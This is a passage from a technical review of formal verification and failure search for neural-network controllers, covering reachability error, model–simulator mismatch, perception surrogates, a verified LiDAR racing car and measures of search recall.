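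More flexible shapes reduce the error but can be harder to compute with. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER, which uses boxes, with CORA on discrete-time versions of the ARCH benchmarks. On the unicycle, whose reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns, CORA needed 13 seconds and CLIPPER needed 79. On attitude control, with six state variables, CLIPPER succeeded in 3.5 seconds and CORA returned no verdict. The researchers attribute CORA's failure to the computation its set description requires in higher dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA verified both attitude control and the twelve-variable quadrotor in the continuous-time contest.

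Even a small error in the bounds can cause a false alarm if the system passes close to the unsafe set, as in the docking benchmark and perhaps in the failed HorizontalCAS proof for two aircraft at equal speeds.

### Remedies and their costs

Splitting the sets more finely reduces both errors, but quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Analysing several steps at once reduces the multi-step error without adding cells. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that this gives tighter bounds than step-by-step analysis but takes more computation. In the braking study, the combined network contained a copy of the generator and the controller for each step, and Cai and colleagues found it impractical to analyse more than three steps at once.

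ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to avoid short steps by assuming that the controller acts continuously. Within each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error range, which an ordinary reachability tool can handle. This raised the verified share to 84%, compared with 0% at a hundred decisions per second.

The result is a proof only if the network's output stays within the error range, which the researchers had estimated from samples. When they tried to confirm the range with two network verifiers, the verifiers ran out of time or crashed on about 80% of the cells. The verifiers confirmed most of the remaining cells but found a few where the network exceeded the range by around 5%. Widening the range by a tenth lowered the verified share only to 83%, but most cells still lacked confirmation.

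Another option is to choose a controller that is easier to bound. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that apply one fixed action throughout each grid cell, much like Bak and Tran's rounded ACAS Xu controller, so the verifier doesn't need to bound a network. But the verifier still encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step, so error still builds up over multiple steps.

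Training can also make an ordinary network easier to bound. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* computes a box $[\underline{x}_t, \overline{x}_t]$ around the reachable states for every step $t$ during training, and adds the total volume of these boxes to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t} \prod_{i} \left(\overline{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right),$$

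where $i$ runs over the state variables. The bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to shrink the boxes.

The experiment compared two policies for a simulated vehicle, one trained with a weight of 4 on this term and one with a weight of 0.05. In sampled runs they behaved almost identically and reached nearly the same states. The computed boxes were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger weight, so a fast verifier could obtain useful bounds on it. The other policy would have needed a slower, more precise analysis. The two navigation policies in the ARCH contest showed a similar difference.

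The volume term competes with other training goals, such as reaching a target, so a larger weight could in principle worsen the policy's behaviour. The term also encourages tight bounds without guaranteeing them, so an engineer still has to verify the finished policy. The experiments used small networks, with 64 hidden neurons for the vehicle and 96 for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. It is unclear how well the method would work for a controller that receives camera images.

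## When the verified model and the simulator differ

Tighter bounds make a verifier's result more precise without making the model more accurate. Let $R^M_t$ be the states that the verified model can reach at step $t$, and $R^S_t$ the states that the simulator can reach from the same starting set. A proof establishes that no $R^M_t$ overlaps the unsafe set. If $R^S_t$ includes a state outside $R^M_t$, that state may be unsafe. In that case, the proof about the model and the failure found in the simulator are both correct.

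Every safety proof about the model carries over to the simulator if

$$R^S_t \subseteq R^M_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Control engineers call this condition *reachset conformance*. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), it is both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary because if the simulator could reach a state that the model can't, the property "never enter that state" would hold for the model but not the simulator.

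### Where the two differ

Researchers often simplify a system's dynamics so that a tool can handle them. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified a small racing car. They set its slip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it moves, to zero because most tools did not support the inverse tangent in its formula. At the largest steering angle, 15 degrees, the formula gives a slip angle of 7.6 degrees, so at top speed the model leaves out a sideways motion of about 0.3 metres per second. The researchers saw no significant loss of accuracy from this simplification.

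Checking or updating a model only at fixed time steps can produce false collisions or miss real ones. In Akinwande and colleagues' version of the emergency-braking model, the car moves in steps of 0.05 seconds at the speed it had when the step began. A braking car slows down during the step, so the model overestimates the distance it covers. Under constant braking from 30 metres per second to a stop, the excess adds up to 0.75 metres, and some of the model's collisions would not happen in continuous time. Bak and Tran's check runs only once a second, so it can miss a collision that occurs between checks.

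The braking model also assumes that each command takes effect at once. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) found a dead time of 0.14 seconds in the hydraulic unit on a test bench for car brakes (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*). A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time, which is the width of seven cells in the braking grid.

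Delay can also make a controller overshoot. Take the earlier system in which the action $-0.5x$ halves the state at every step. If each action arrives one step late, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-1}.$$

From a resting state of 1, the delayed system moves to 0.5, 0 and then −0.25. If states below −0.2 are unsafe, the delayed system fails even though the version without delay is provably safe.

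Sensor noise caused most of the problems on the racing car. The car measures distances with LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and detects their return. The verified model gives the exact distance to the nearest wall along each ray. On the real car, a shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the sensor then reports that nothing is there.

A perception surrogate may also be unable to produce some images. For the colour version of the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues trained a surrogate whose only environmental input is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. It has no setting for rain, and its sun never drops below the horizon, so a proof that uses it does not cover wet roads or night driving.

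### Failures that exist only in the model

A surrogate may also produce inputs that the simulator never would. A search on the surrogate can then find a failure that replay on the surrogate confirms but that never occurs in the simulator. Tighter bounds do not remove such a failure, because it does not come from over-approximation.

With the braking surrogate, for example, Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun's altitude fixed during each training run, but their verification lets it take a new value at every step, 20 times a second. The procedure therefore counts a collision as a failure even if it requires the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. Fixing the altitude for the whole run would require the verifier to preserve the link between the images at different steps. Katz and colleagues reduced a similar problem by trimming the range of their generator's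 latent variables.

Replaying a failure in the simulator can separate real failures from unrealistic ones, but only if the simulator can recreate the conditions. For example, an engineer can set the sun's altitude in CARLA, the driving simulator used for the braking task, but CARLA has no setting that corresponds to a latent value of 0.6 in a generator whose latent variables are unlabeled.

### Comparing perception surrogates

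In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that unlabelled latent variables harm verification because nobody knows which values correspond to real conditions. Researchers therefore choose a wide range, and the verifier has to consider far more images than the camera produces. Their deterministic world model has no latent variables and generates one image for each state.

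They train it on two kinds of error. The first is the difference between the drawn image and the real one, with more weight on pixels that affect the controller. The second is the difference between the actions the controller chooses for the two images. To find the pixels that affect the controller, they cover one small patch of an image at a time and measure how much the controller's action changes.

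The table compares this model with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the type of generator that Katz and colleagues used. Each cell lists the GAN's error first. The last column shows how far closed-loop runs with the surrogate departed from runs with the real camera, as a share of the state range.

| Task | Mean squared image error | Action error | Departure of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.0273 → 0.0019 | 0.064 → 0.014 | 5.5% → 0.8% |
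| Mountain car | 0.0480 → 0.0029 | 0.311 → 0.018 | 3.5% → 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.0076 → 0.0008 | 0.020 → 0.013 | 0.13% → 0.08% |
| Braking | 0.0254 → 0.0080 | 0.123 → 0.025 | 5.3% → 4.5% |

Image error alone does not reliably predict how the closed loop behaves. When Geng and colleagues trained the mountain-car model without the action term, its images were slightly more accurate, but its action error was 13 times as large and its runs deviated by 3.05%, almost as much as the GAN's. On the braking task, the action error fell to about a fifth of the GAN's, but the runs barely improved. This may be partly because, at each step of the "real" braking runs, the researchers used the recorded picture with the nearest distance instead of rendering a new one.

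The action term also ties the surrogate to one controller. When Geng and colleagues gave the term a very large weight, the image error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its level without the term, but the runs still matched well. The surrogate reproduced what that controller responds to rather than what the camera shows. An engineer who retrains the controller would have to recheck such a surrogate and perhaps replace it.

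Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model leaves out the variation that makes vision-based control hard to verify. Their stochastic world model generates an image from the state and from latent variables that represent physical quantities, such as the sun's altitude. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent variables only rescale and shift the image's values near the end of generation.

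Each design suits its own benchmarks. The images of CartPole, the mountain car and the pendulum are simple drawings that depend only on the state, so a latent variable would have nothing to represent. The image of an outdoor road also depends on the time of day, and a latent variable can represent that variation.

Akinwande and colleagues measured fidelity on images they did not use in their own training. Structural similarity equals 1 for identical images, and a lower pixel error is better.

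| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Smaller Katz GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
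| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison favours the world models. They are trained to maximise structural similarity, whereas GANs are trained to produce images that look real. The colour world model received the true sun altitude for each test image, while the GANs had to use the middle of their latent range. The braking GANs' training images are unpublished, so those GANs may have learned from differently rendered scenes. The taxiing results are the most convincing, because all the surrogates learned from the same released images. The smaller Katz GAN had an advantage in that comparison because it had trained on the test images.

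The type of surrogate determines what a proof covers:

| Surrogate | What a safety proof covers |
|---|---|
| GAN with unlabelled latents | Every image the GAN draws for latent values in a chosen range, which matches no known set of conditions |
| Deterministic world model | One image per state, and so one fixed appearance of the scene |
| Stochastic world model | Every image the model draws for a stated physical range, such as any sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees |

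Both research groups measured fidelity on test images, but neither proved a limit on the difference between surrogate and camera.

In simple scenes, a verifier can avoid learned images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a scene into its moving parts and describes how each part shifts or turns as the state changes. For a two-link robot arm, the first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates and moves with the end of the first. The method uses these motions to compute a lower and an upper bound on every pixel, so the resulting set contains every image that the geometric description allows. Someone must identify every part and its motion, which is practical for a drawn pendulum but much harder for a street.

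### A verified racing car on real hardware

Ivanov and colleagues tested verified controllers on a physical car one-tenth of full size. It drives at up to 2.4 metres per second through hallways with right-angled turns. They trained twelve networks to steer the car from 21 LiDAR rays, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They then used the tool Verisig to check that the car stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to get through one turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway.

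Verisig proved this for seven of the networks. The other five are unresolved because the analysis ran out of time on four and the software crashed on the fifth.

The researchers then ran each network on the real car in hallways of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times without covers.

| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, no covers |
|---|---|---|
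| 2 verified, DDPG | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 4 unresolved, DDPG | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 unresolved, TD3 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The seven verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 without covers. One network crashed in all ten of its runs without covers. The proofs still hold for the model, which contained no deflected rays. Ivanov and colleagues attribute even the crashes in the covered hallways to LiDAR faults they could not eliminate. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the deflected rays as adversarial noise that makes gaps appear in the walls.

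Ivanov and colleagues' crash counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the LiDAR model is accurate. In the covered hallways, the verified networks crashed in 9% of runs and the unresolved ones in 10%, so a proof made no visible difference there. Without covers, the training algorithm mattered far more than the verification result. DDPG networks crashed in 38 of 60 runs, compared with 6 of 60 for TD3 networks.

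How hard a network was to verify may have been more informative than whether it was verified. Verisig verified five TD3 networks by dividing the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide, but it needed slices of 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG networks it verified. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs narrower slices may be more sensitive to changes in its inputs. Two DDPG networks that Verisig could not verify at all were exceptions to this pattern, crashing only twice each in ten runs without covers.

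### Adding measured error to the model

Engineers can make a model conform to recorded behaviour by widening what it allows. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues added uncertain terms to ordinary equations for pressure and friction. A linear program then chose ranges for these terms that kept the reachable sets small while still containing all six of the recorded runs they used, including one with a wet brake and one with a corroded surface. The resulting sets also contained two runs that they had held back.

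The more runs the model has to contain, the more likely it is to contain the next one. If the program fits $d$ parameters to $n$ runs, then

$$\text{expected probability that the model contains a new run} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

With five parameters, 500 runs give at least 99%, while six runs give only 29%. Lützow and colleagues therefore say that a useful guarantee for the brake would need many more tests. The formula gives an average over the possible recorded data sets, so a particular data set can do worse. It also assumes that the new run and the recorded ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. In practice, the new run must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

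The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change. Every brake test used the same commanded pressure, so the formula doesn't cover gentler braking. After a change in the hardware or software, engineers can widen the ranges by judgement and repeat the safety proof, but they have no statistical guarantee until they have recorded enough new runs.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) tests this approach on recordings from an industrial robot. With seven parameters and 200 recordings, the formula guarantees that a fitted model will reproduce 96.5% of new recordings on average, and one such model reproduced about 98%. The guarantee does not cover longer runs or the raw measurements, because each recording lasts only half a second and the researchers smoothed the signals first.

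More data can't remove the need for an assumption about unrecorded situations. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if the model's error is unrestricted outside the data, a method that is always sound must return either no answer or an arbitrarily wide set. A limit on how quickly the error changes between states makes the set finite, but the user has to supply that limit.

### From a proof to a probability

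A statistical bound on the surrogate's or sensor's error can turn a proof into a probabilistic guarantee. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound the error of the perception network's estimates and leave the camera out of the model. In the simplest version of this approach, an engineer does the following:

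1. Record $N$ runs and note the largest estimation error in each.
2. Sort these errors and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound $b$.
3. Prove that the system is safe if the error can take any value up to $b$ at every step.

If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its error stays within $b$ throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the run is safe with at least that probability. For 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. Because the bound covers whole runs, it avoids the problem in Lin and colleagues' taxiing analysis, where a few images outside the bounds could affect many runs. The guarantee still requires an accurate plant model.

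Suppose the recorded runs were all by day, but 30% of later runs are at night, when the error always exceeds $b$. The probability that a run falls outside the guarantee can then rise from 5% to 33.5%. Replacing the controller can also raise this probability, because a new controller may take the system into states where the perception network makes larger errors.

A single bound for all situations can be too loose for a proof, for instance when a camera blurs only at high speed. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and give each region its own bound. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies similar statistical methods to a learned model of the dynamics.

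Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use probability only for the starting state. They sample starting states and try to prove each one safe for every image within a margin $\epsilon$ of one that a GAN can generate. With 2,000 samples, the statistical correction is 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so even if every proof succeeded, the guarantee would cover only 97% of starting states. The guarantee also requires every real image to lie within $\epsilon$ of a generated one, which Ma and colleagues assume but do not measure. They also tested their controllers on a physical racing car, but they scored lane-keeping and did not report crash counts.

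Other researchers directly measure the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound this gap over the entire state space and demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) covers simulators with random disturbances, but its theorem bounds the average next state, so an individual run can still leave the predicted range.

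### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A detailed simulator is also only a model. The taxiing failures described earlier all come from X-Plane, and some may depend on how X-Plane draws a shadow or a painted line. If a simulated failure contradicts a proof, the error may therefore be in the simulator rather than the verified model.

The racing-car study offers some evidence that simulated failures transfer to the real car. After the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues reran their simulation with five randomly chosen LiDAR rays removed near the turn. The table compares the share of safe runs in this simulation with the real car's results without covers. The second column gives the number of neurons in each of the network's two layers.

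| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Safe in simulation | Safe on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulation ranked the networks correctly, and ten real runs are too few to show that any of its percentages is wrong. Akinwande and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Ward and colleagues on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in learned world models transfer to real systems.

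However, the simulation reproduced the crashes only after Ivanov and colleagues had seen them on the real car and added the fault that caused them. Like the verified model, their original simulator did not include missing rays, so a failure search on it could not have found these crashes. Even after adding the fault, they did not manage to train a network that drove safely despite it.

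## How much of a known unsafe set does search find?

A failure search can miss failures even when the simulator contains them. To measure how much it misses, researchers need a reference set of all the starting states from which the controller fails, computed separately from the search. Recall is the share of this set that the search finds. It is unrelated to the generator recall in the taxiing studies, which compares images.

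### Three definitions of recall

Suppose that researchers divide the unsafe set into $m$ parts, and count a part as found once the search has produced at least one failure in it. Then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_{i \in F} w_i,$$

where $F$ contains the parts that the search found and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Different weights give different measures:

- *Recall by volume* weights each part by its share of the unsafe volume.
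- *Recall by probability mass* weights each part by its share of the failure probability, under some model of the conditions in service.
- *Recall by failure mode* treats each distinct way of failing as one part and gives every part the weight $1/m$.

These measures can disagree sharply. Take an invented controller that fails in three ways:

| | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe volume | 1% | 95% | 4% |
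| Share of failure probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |

A search that finds only A has a recall of 1% by volume, 90% by probability mass and 33% by mode. A search that finds only B has 95%, 9% and 33%. Finding A matters more to an operator who wants fewer accidents next year, but for an engineer looking for design errors, either search misses two of the three. Volume is a natural choice if nobody knows how often each situation will occur, and it equals probability mass if all starting states are equally likely.

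All three measures also depend on how finely the researchers divide the set. A failing run begins at a single point, which has no volume, so the researchers have to decide how large a region each failure counts for. A single failure gives 100% recall if the whole unsafe set is one part, but thousands of failures may give a recall close to zero if the parts are tiny.

### Where reference sets come from

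| Method | What the set describes | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerating a finite or rounded system | Closed-loop failures | Yes, for that system |
| Backward sets for a piecewise linear system | Closed-loop failures | Yes, if the action is constant on each piece |
| Enumerating inputs that produce an unsafe action | Single decisions | With some methods |
| Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on a grid | Closed-loop failures | No |

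*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes an exact method for finite systems. It starts with a list of the failure states and works backwards, adding every state in which each available action can lead to a state already on the list. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but Schmalz and Jain call the method unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to work through.

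Their unsafe set also answers a different question from the one a tester asks. They call a state unsafe if *no* controller can be sure of avoiding failure from it, while a tester wants the states from which *this* controller can fail. Let $V = 1$ mean that failure is possible and $V = 0$ that it is not. Outside the failure states, where both values are 1, the two definitions are

$$V^\pi(s) = \max_{s'} V^\pi(s') \ \text{ after action } \pi(s), \qquad V^*(s) = \min_a \max_{s'} V^*(s') \ \text{ after action } a.$$

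Suppose a car is closing in on a slower one at 15 metres per second. With full braking at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to match the other car's speed, but its controller brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 37.5 metres. The car crashes from both 20 and 30 metres away, but only the crash from 20 metres is unavoidable. The reference set must include both starts, because a set of only unavoidable crashes would leave out the failures that the controller is responsible for. The set of unavoidable failures, or losing set, is available for some small systems, such as the cruise-control task of Kresse and colleagues, which has only two state variables.

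Bak and Tran's backward sets describe one particular controller. Each backward step is exact for the rounded system, but the pieces they start from cover slightly more than the collision zone. For example, four 500-foot squares cover a circle with a 500-foot radius and also the corners outside it. The algorithm also stops working on a piece as soon as it finds one path to a permitted starting state. It therefore shows that failures exist but doesn't measure the volume of all the dangerous starts, so the published results can't be used to calculate recall by volume. Continuing past the first path would give the complete set but take more computation.

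Other methods list all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues write this set as

$$\Gamma = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}\},$$

where $f$ is the policy network, $\mathcal{X}$ the inputs under study and $\mathcal{Y}$ the unsafe outputs. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On VCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the exact calculation took 6,352 seconds. The approximate method PREMAP covered 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds, without including any safe inputs. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On three other tasks, approximate methods covered between 75% and 90%.

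These percentages are a form of recall by volume, but they apply to single decisions. Covering 90% of the unsafe inputs therefore doesn't mean covering 90% of the closed-loop failures.

A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation covers whole runs, but it computes values only at grid points. Its errors affect recall most when the unsafe region is thin, because the region may fit between the points. If a search found a real failure there, the failure would appear to lie outside the reference set.

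### Bounds on recall

If no exact set is available, a verifier can still limit the possible values of recall. Let $F$ now stand for the region that the search found, $M$ for an over-approximation of the unsafe set and $L$ for an under-approximation, in which every state really fails. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(F)}{\mathrm{vol}(M)} \;\le\; \text{recall by volume} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(F)}{\mathrm{vol}(F \cup L)}.$$

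*BURNS* (2025) is one source of backward under-approximations for systems with neural controllers.

The emergency-braking study gives an unusually good lower bound on recall, the share of unsafe cells that search finds. Simulation found collisions in 3,463 of the 7,331 cells that the first proofs left open, so recall was at least 47%. Later proofs raised this bound to 3,463 out of 3,464, or 99.97%. But the search used 50 million simulations on a system with only two state variables, and more than a third of the cells were unsafe.

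Calculating recall by mass requires the total failure probability instead of a volume. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute upper and lower bounds on this probability for neural policies in planning problems. Suppose a policy has one starting state and purely random outcomes, and a verifier shows that its failure probability is between 1% and 2%. If a search has found failing runs with a combined probability of 0.8%, its recall by mass is between 40% and 80%. Such bounds are hard to get with general-purpose tools, and existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the problems in a first comparison.

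### Expected recall of random sampling

Suppose that one random run fails in mode $i$ with probability $p_i$. By the earlier formula for clean runs, at least one of $N$ independent runs finds this mode with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$. Finding it adds $w_i$ to the recall. Expected values add up whether or not the modes are independent, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recall}] = \sum_i w_i\left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right).$$

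The simulated collision rates for ACAS Xu show how much the weights matter. We can treat each flight type as one failure mode, assume both types are equally common, and run 1.5 million encounters of each.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability per run | 1.1 in 100,000 | 4.7 in 100 million |
| Chance of finding the mode | Over 99.99% | 6.8% |
| Weight by probability mass | 99.6% | 0.4% |
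| Weight by mode | 50% | 50% |

The expected recall is 99.6% by mass and 53% by mode. The 53% is an average over tests, of which about 93% would find only the level-flight mode (50% recall) and the rest would find both (100%). An expected recall of 95% by mode would require about 49 million encounters of each type. Recall by volume has no clear meaning across the two encounter types, because only one has a countdown among its state variables.

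The 99.6% expected recall by mass depends on treating all level-flight collisions as one mode. A batch contains about 17 of these collisions, which can belong to at most 17 different kinds. If an engineer divided level-flight collisions into 100 equally likely kinds, each kind would have only a 16% chance of appearing in a batch, and expected recall by mass would fall to 16%.

Dividing the unsafe set into more modes can also lower recall by mode while hardly affecting recall by mass. Suppose level-flight collisions with an ownship faster than 500 feet per second count as a separate mode. Backreachability showed that such collisions exist, but none occurred in 150 million simulations, so their probability is probably below 2 in 100 million. A batch then has at most about a 3% chance of finding one, and the expected recall over the three modes is at most 37%.

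The formula does not apply to the single runs of a guided search, but it does apply to repetitions of the whole search. If one complete search finds mode $i$ with probability $q_i$, then $R$ independent repetitions have an expected recall of

$$\sum_i w_i\left(1-(1-q_i)^R\right).$$

Repetition helps with modes that the search finds occasionally. If the guidance always leads away from a mode, $q_i$ is zero and repeating the search will not find it.

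### Reinforcement learning against reachability analysis

*Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis* (Johansson, Molina Acosta and colleagues, 2021) compares a search directly with a computed set. The study tested an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The controller is linear and not learned; only the adversary used reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows how well such a search works, but we can learn little from it about failures of neural controllers.

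For a linear system in discrete time, reachability analysis can calculate exactly which starting states allow disturbances to cause a failure. *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving* (Johansson, 2021) illustrates search with an adversary that drives the leading car and adds errors to the following car's sensors. Instead of calculating these states, the adversary learned from a reward for causing a crash in time, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

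During training, the adversary also learns a value function, an estimate of its expected future reward from each state. The value is high in states from which the adversary should be able to cause a failure easily. The researchers could therefore compare the exact set with a map of the whole state space instead of with a list of failing runs.

The paper's abstract reports "good agreement" between the two, and Johansson's thesis calls it a "fair correspondence". Neither gives a percentage, which would depend on the value above which a state counts as unsafe. A low threshold would raise recall but also label more safe states as unsafe. A high value is only a prediction of failure until someone runs the adversary from that state and gets one.

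The search covered more of the space of states and disturbances than the exact analysis did. According to Johansson and colleagues, it could also handle saturation (physical limits such as a maximum braking force), which reachability analysis dealt with poorly. In a preliminary test on a steering problem with more state variables, the search found failures, but reachability analysis produced no answer in reasonable time, so we can't tell what share of the failures the search found. Johansson also warns that the search took a lot of computation even for the simple cruise controller and might not be feasible with a complex simulator.

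### Tests of policies from AI planning

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) tested learned policies on planning problems where an action can have several outcomes. In one problem, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, but its attempts to slow down may fail. The search picks the outcomes, favouring those that bring the state closer to violating the safety condition. If a violation requires several conditions to hold at once, the search scores a state by adding up its distances from each of them, so progress towards any one counts.

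Jain and colleagues ran each version of the search 1,000 times per policy. Guided versions found many more unsafe runs than random choice did on most of the problems with uncertain outcomes. The versions that looked furthest ahead found the most, but also took by far the most time. On the deterministic control problems, including CartPole, all versions behaved identically because there were no outcomes to choose between. No version found an unsafe run in blocksworld, a block-stacking problem. The paper doesn't say whether those policies are safe, so either there were no unsafe runs to find or the search missed them all.

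These counts of unsafe runs don't give recall, because the complete unsafe set is unknown. Most of the problems use whole-number variables with fixed limits, so the set is finite and someone could in principle list it. But value iteration, which needs the whole state space, almost always ran out of its 12 gigabytes of memory while building that space.

Jain and colleagues used exact methods to examine the failures that the search found. They looked for *faults*, decisions that take the system from a state where a safe policy exists to one where none does. Their best method found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and usually only one. Faults offer a fairly objective way to define failure modes, since two runs that contain the same fault can count as one mode. Measuring recall by mode would still require knowing the total number of faults.

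Verifiers for similar policies mostly determine whether a policy is safe, without listing its failures. In the experiments in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023), only the paper's own tool proved any policies safe. Such a proof could establish safety in a case like blocksworld, but measuring recall on an unsafe policy requires its whole failure set.

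Few papers seem to report recall for closed-loop search on learned controllers. One reason may be the lack of standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, which Marzari and colleagues point out. Without such benchmarks, researchers have no shared collection of controllers with known unsafe sets.

### Applying the results to larger systems

A search with high recall on a small system may do much worse on a large one. Random sampling can cover two state variables densely, but not a long sequence of camera images. Search is also least needed on systems with exact reference sets, because the exact method has already found their failures.

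Tuning can make the results look even better. A researcher who knows the unsafe set can adjust the score, the restarts and the size of each change until the search finds all of it. The fair test is a different controller, whose unsafe set was not used in the tuning. A method's advantage may not carry over even where no reference set exists. In the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, for example, the simpler version of MDPFuzz beat the full one on ACAS Xu.

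Recall is also the wrong measure for adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. If a controller has ten failure modes, a stress test that returns only the most likely failure succeeds, but its recall by mode is 10%.

Other methods search for a variety of failures. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues apply *quality diversity* optimisation, a type of evolutionary search that returns a set of good but different solutions, in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. This suits recall by mode better than a search for a single best failure. But a tester who finds 12 different failures this way still can't tell how many failure modes the controller has.

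## Using proofs to narrow the search for failures

Random sampling often misses rare failures because it spends most of its simulations on safe situations. If a verifier has already proved that some states are safe, a tester can skip simulations that start in those states and stop any simulation that reaches one, because the rest of that run can't contain a failure.

### When pruning loses no failures

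Let $S_k$ be a set of states from which, according to a proof, no run reaches the unsafe set within $k$ steps. In a search with a horizon of $T$ steps, a run at step $t$ has $T-t$ steps left. The tester can stop it if

$$s_t \in S_k \quad \text{and} \quad k \ge T - t.$$

In a 50-step search, a 20-step proof justifies stopping a run only from step 30 onwards, and it doesn't justify discarding any starting states. An *invariant set* contains no unsafe state and no run can leave it, so the search can stop a run as soon as it enters the set and can discard any starting states inside it. The verified cells in Katz and colleagues' taxiing analysis form an invariant set because every successor of a verified cell is also verified.

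The proof also has to cover the network weights, dynamics and unsafe set used in the search, and every disturbance the search can apply. A proof about a different model is enough if that model can reach every state the simulator can. The proved region must describe the complete state. In ACAS Xu, it must include the previous advisory as well as positions, headings and speeds, because the previous advisory determines which network runs next.

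A proof about a simpler model can hide real failures. The earlier system halves its state at every step, but if each action arrives one step late, the state can fall below −0.2, into the unsafe set. Without the delay, the range from 0 to 1 is an invariant set. In a simulator with the delay, a run that starts from rest at $x_0$ passes through $0.5x_0$, 0 and $-0.25x_0$, so it fails whenever $x_0$ is above 0.8.

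If the tester samples starts between 0 and 2 and prunes with the simpler model's proof, the search discards all starts up to 1. It stops the remaining runs after one step, when the state has fallen to 1 or less. The search therefore finds no failures, although 60% of the starts lead to one. To catch such a mismatch, the tester can leave a few runs unpruned. Here, five unpruned runs would have a 99% chance of including a failure, though finding rarer failures would take many more.

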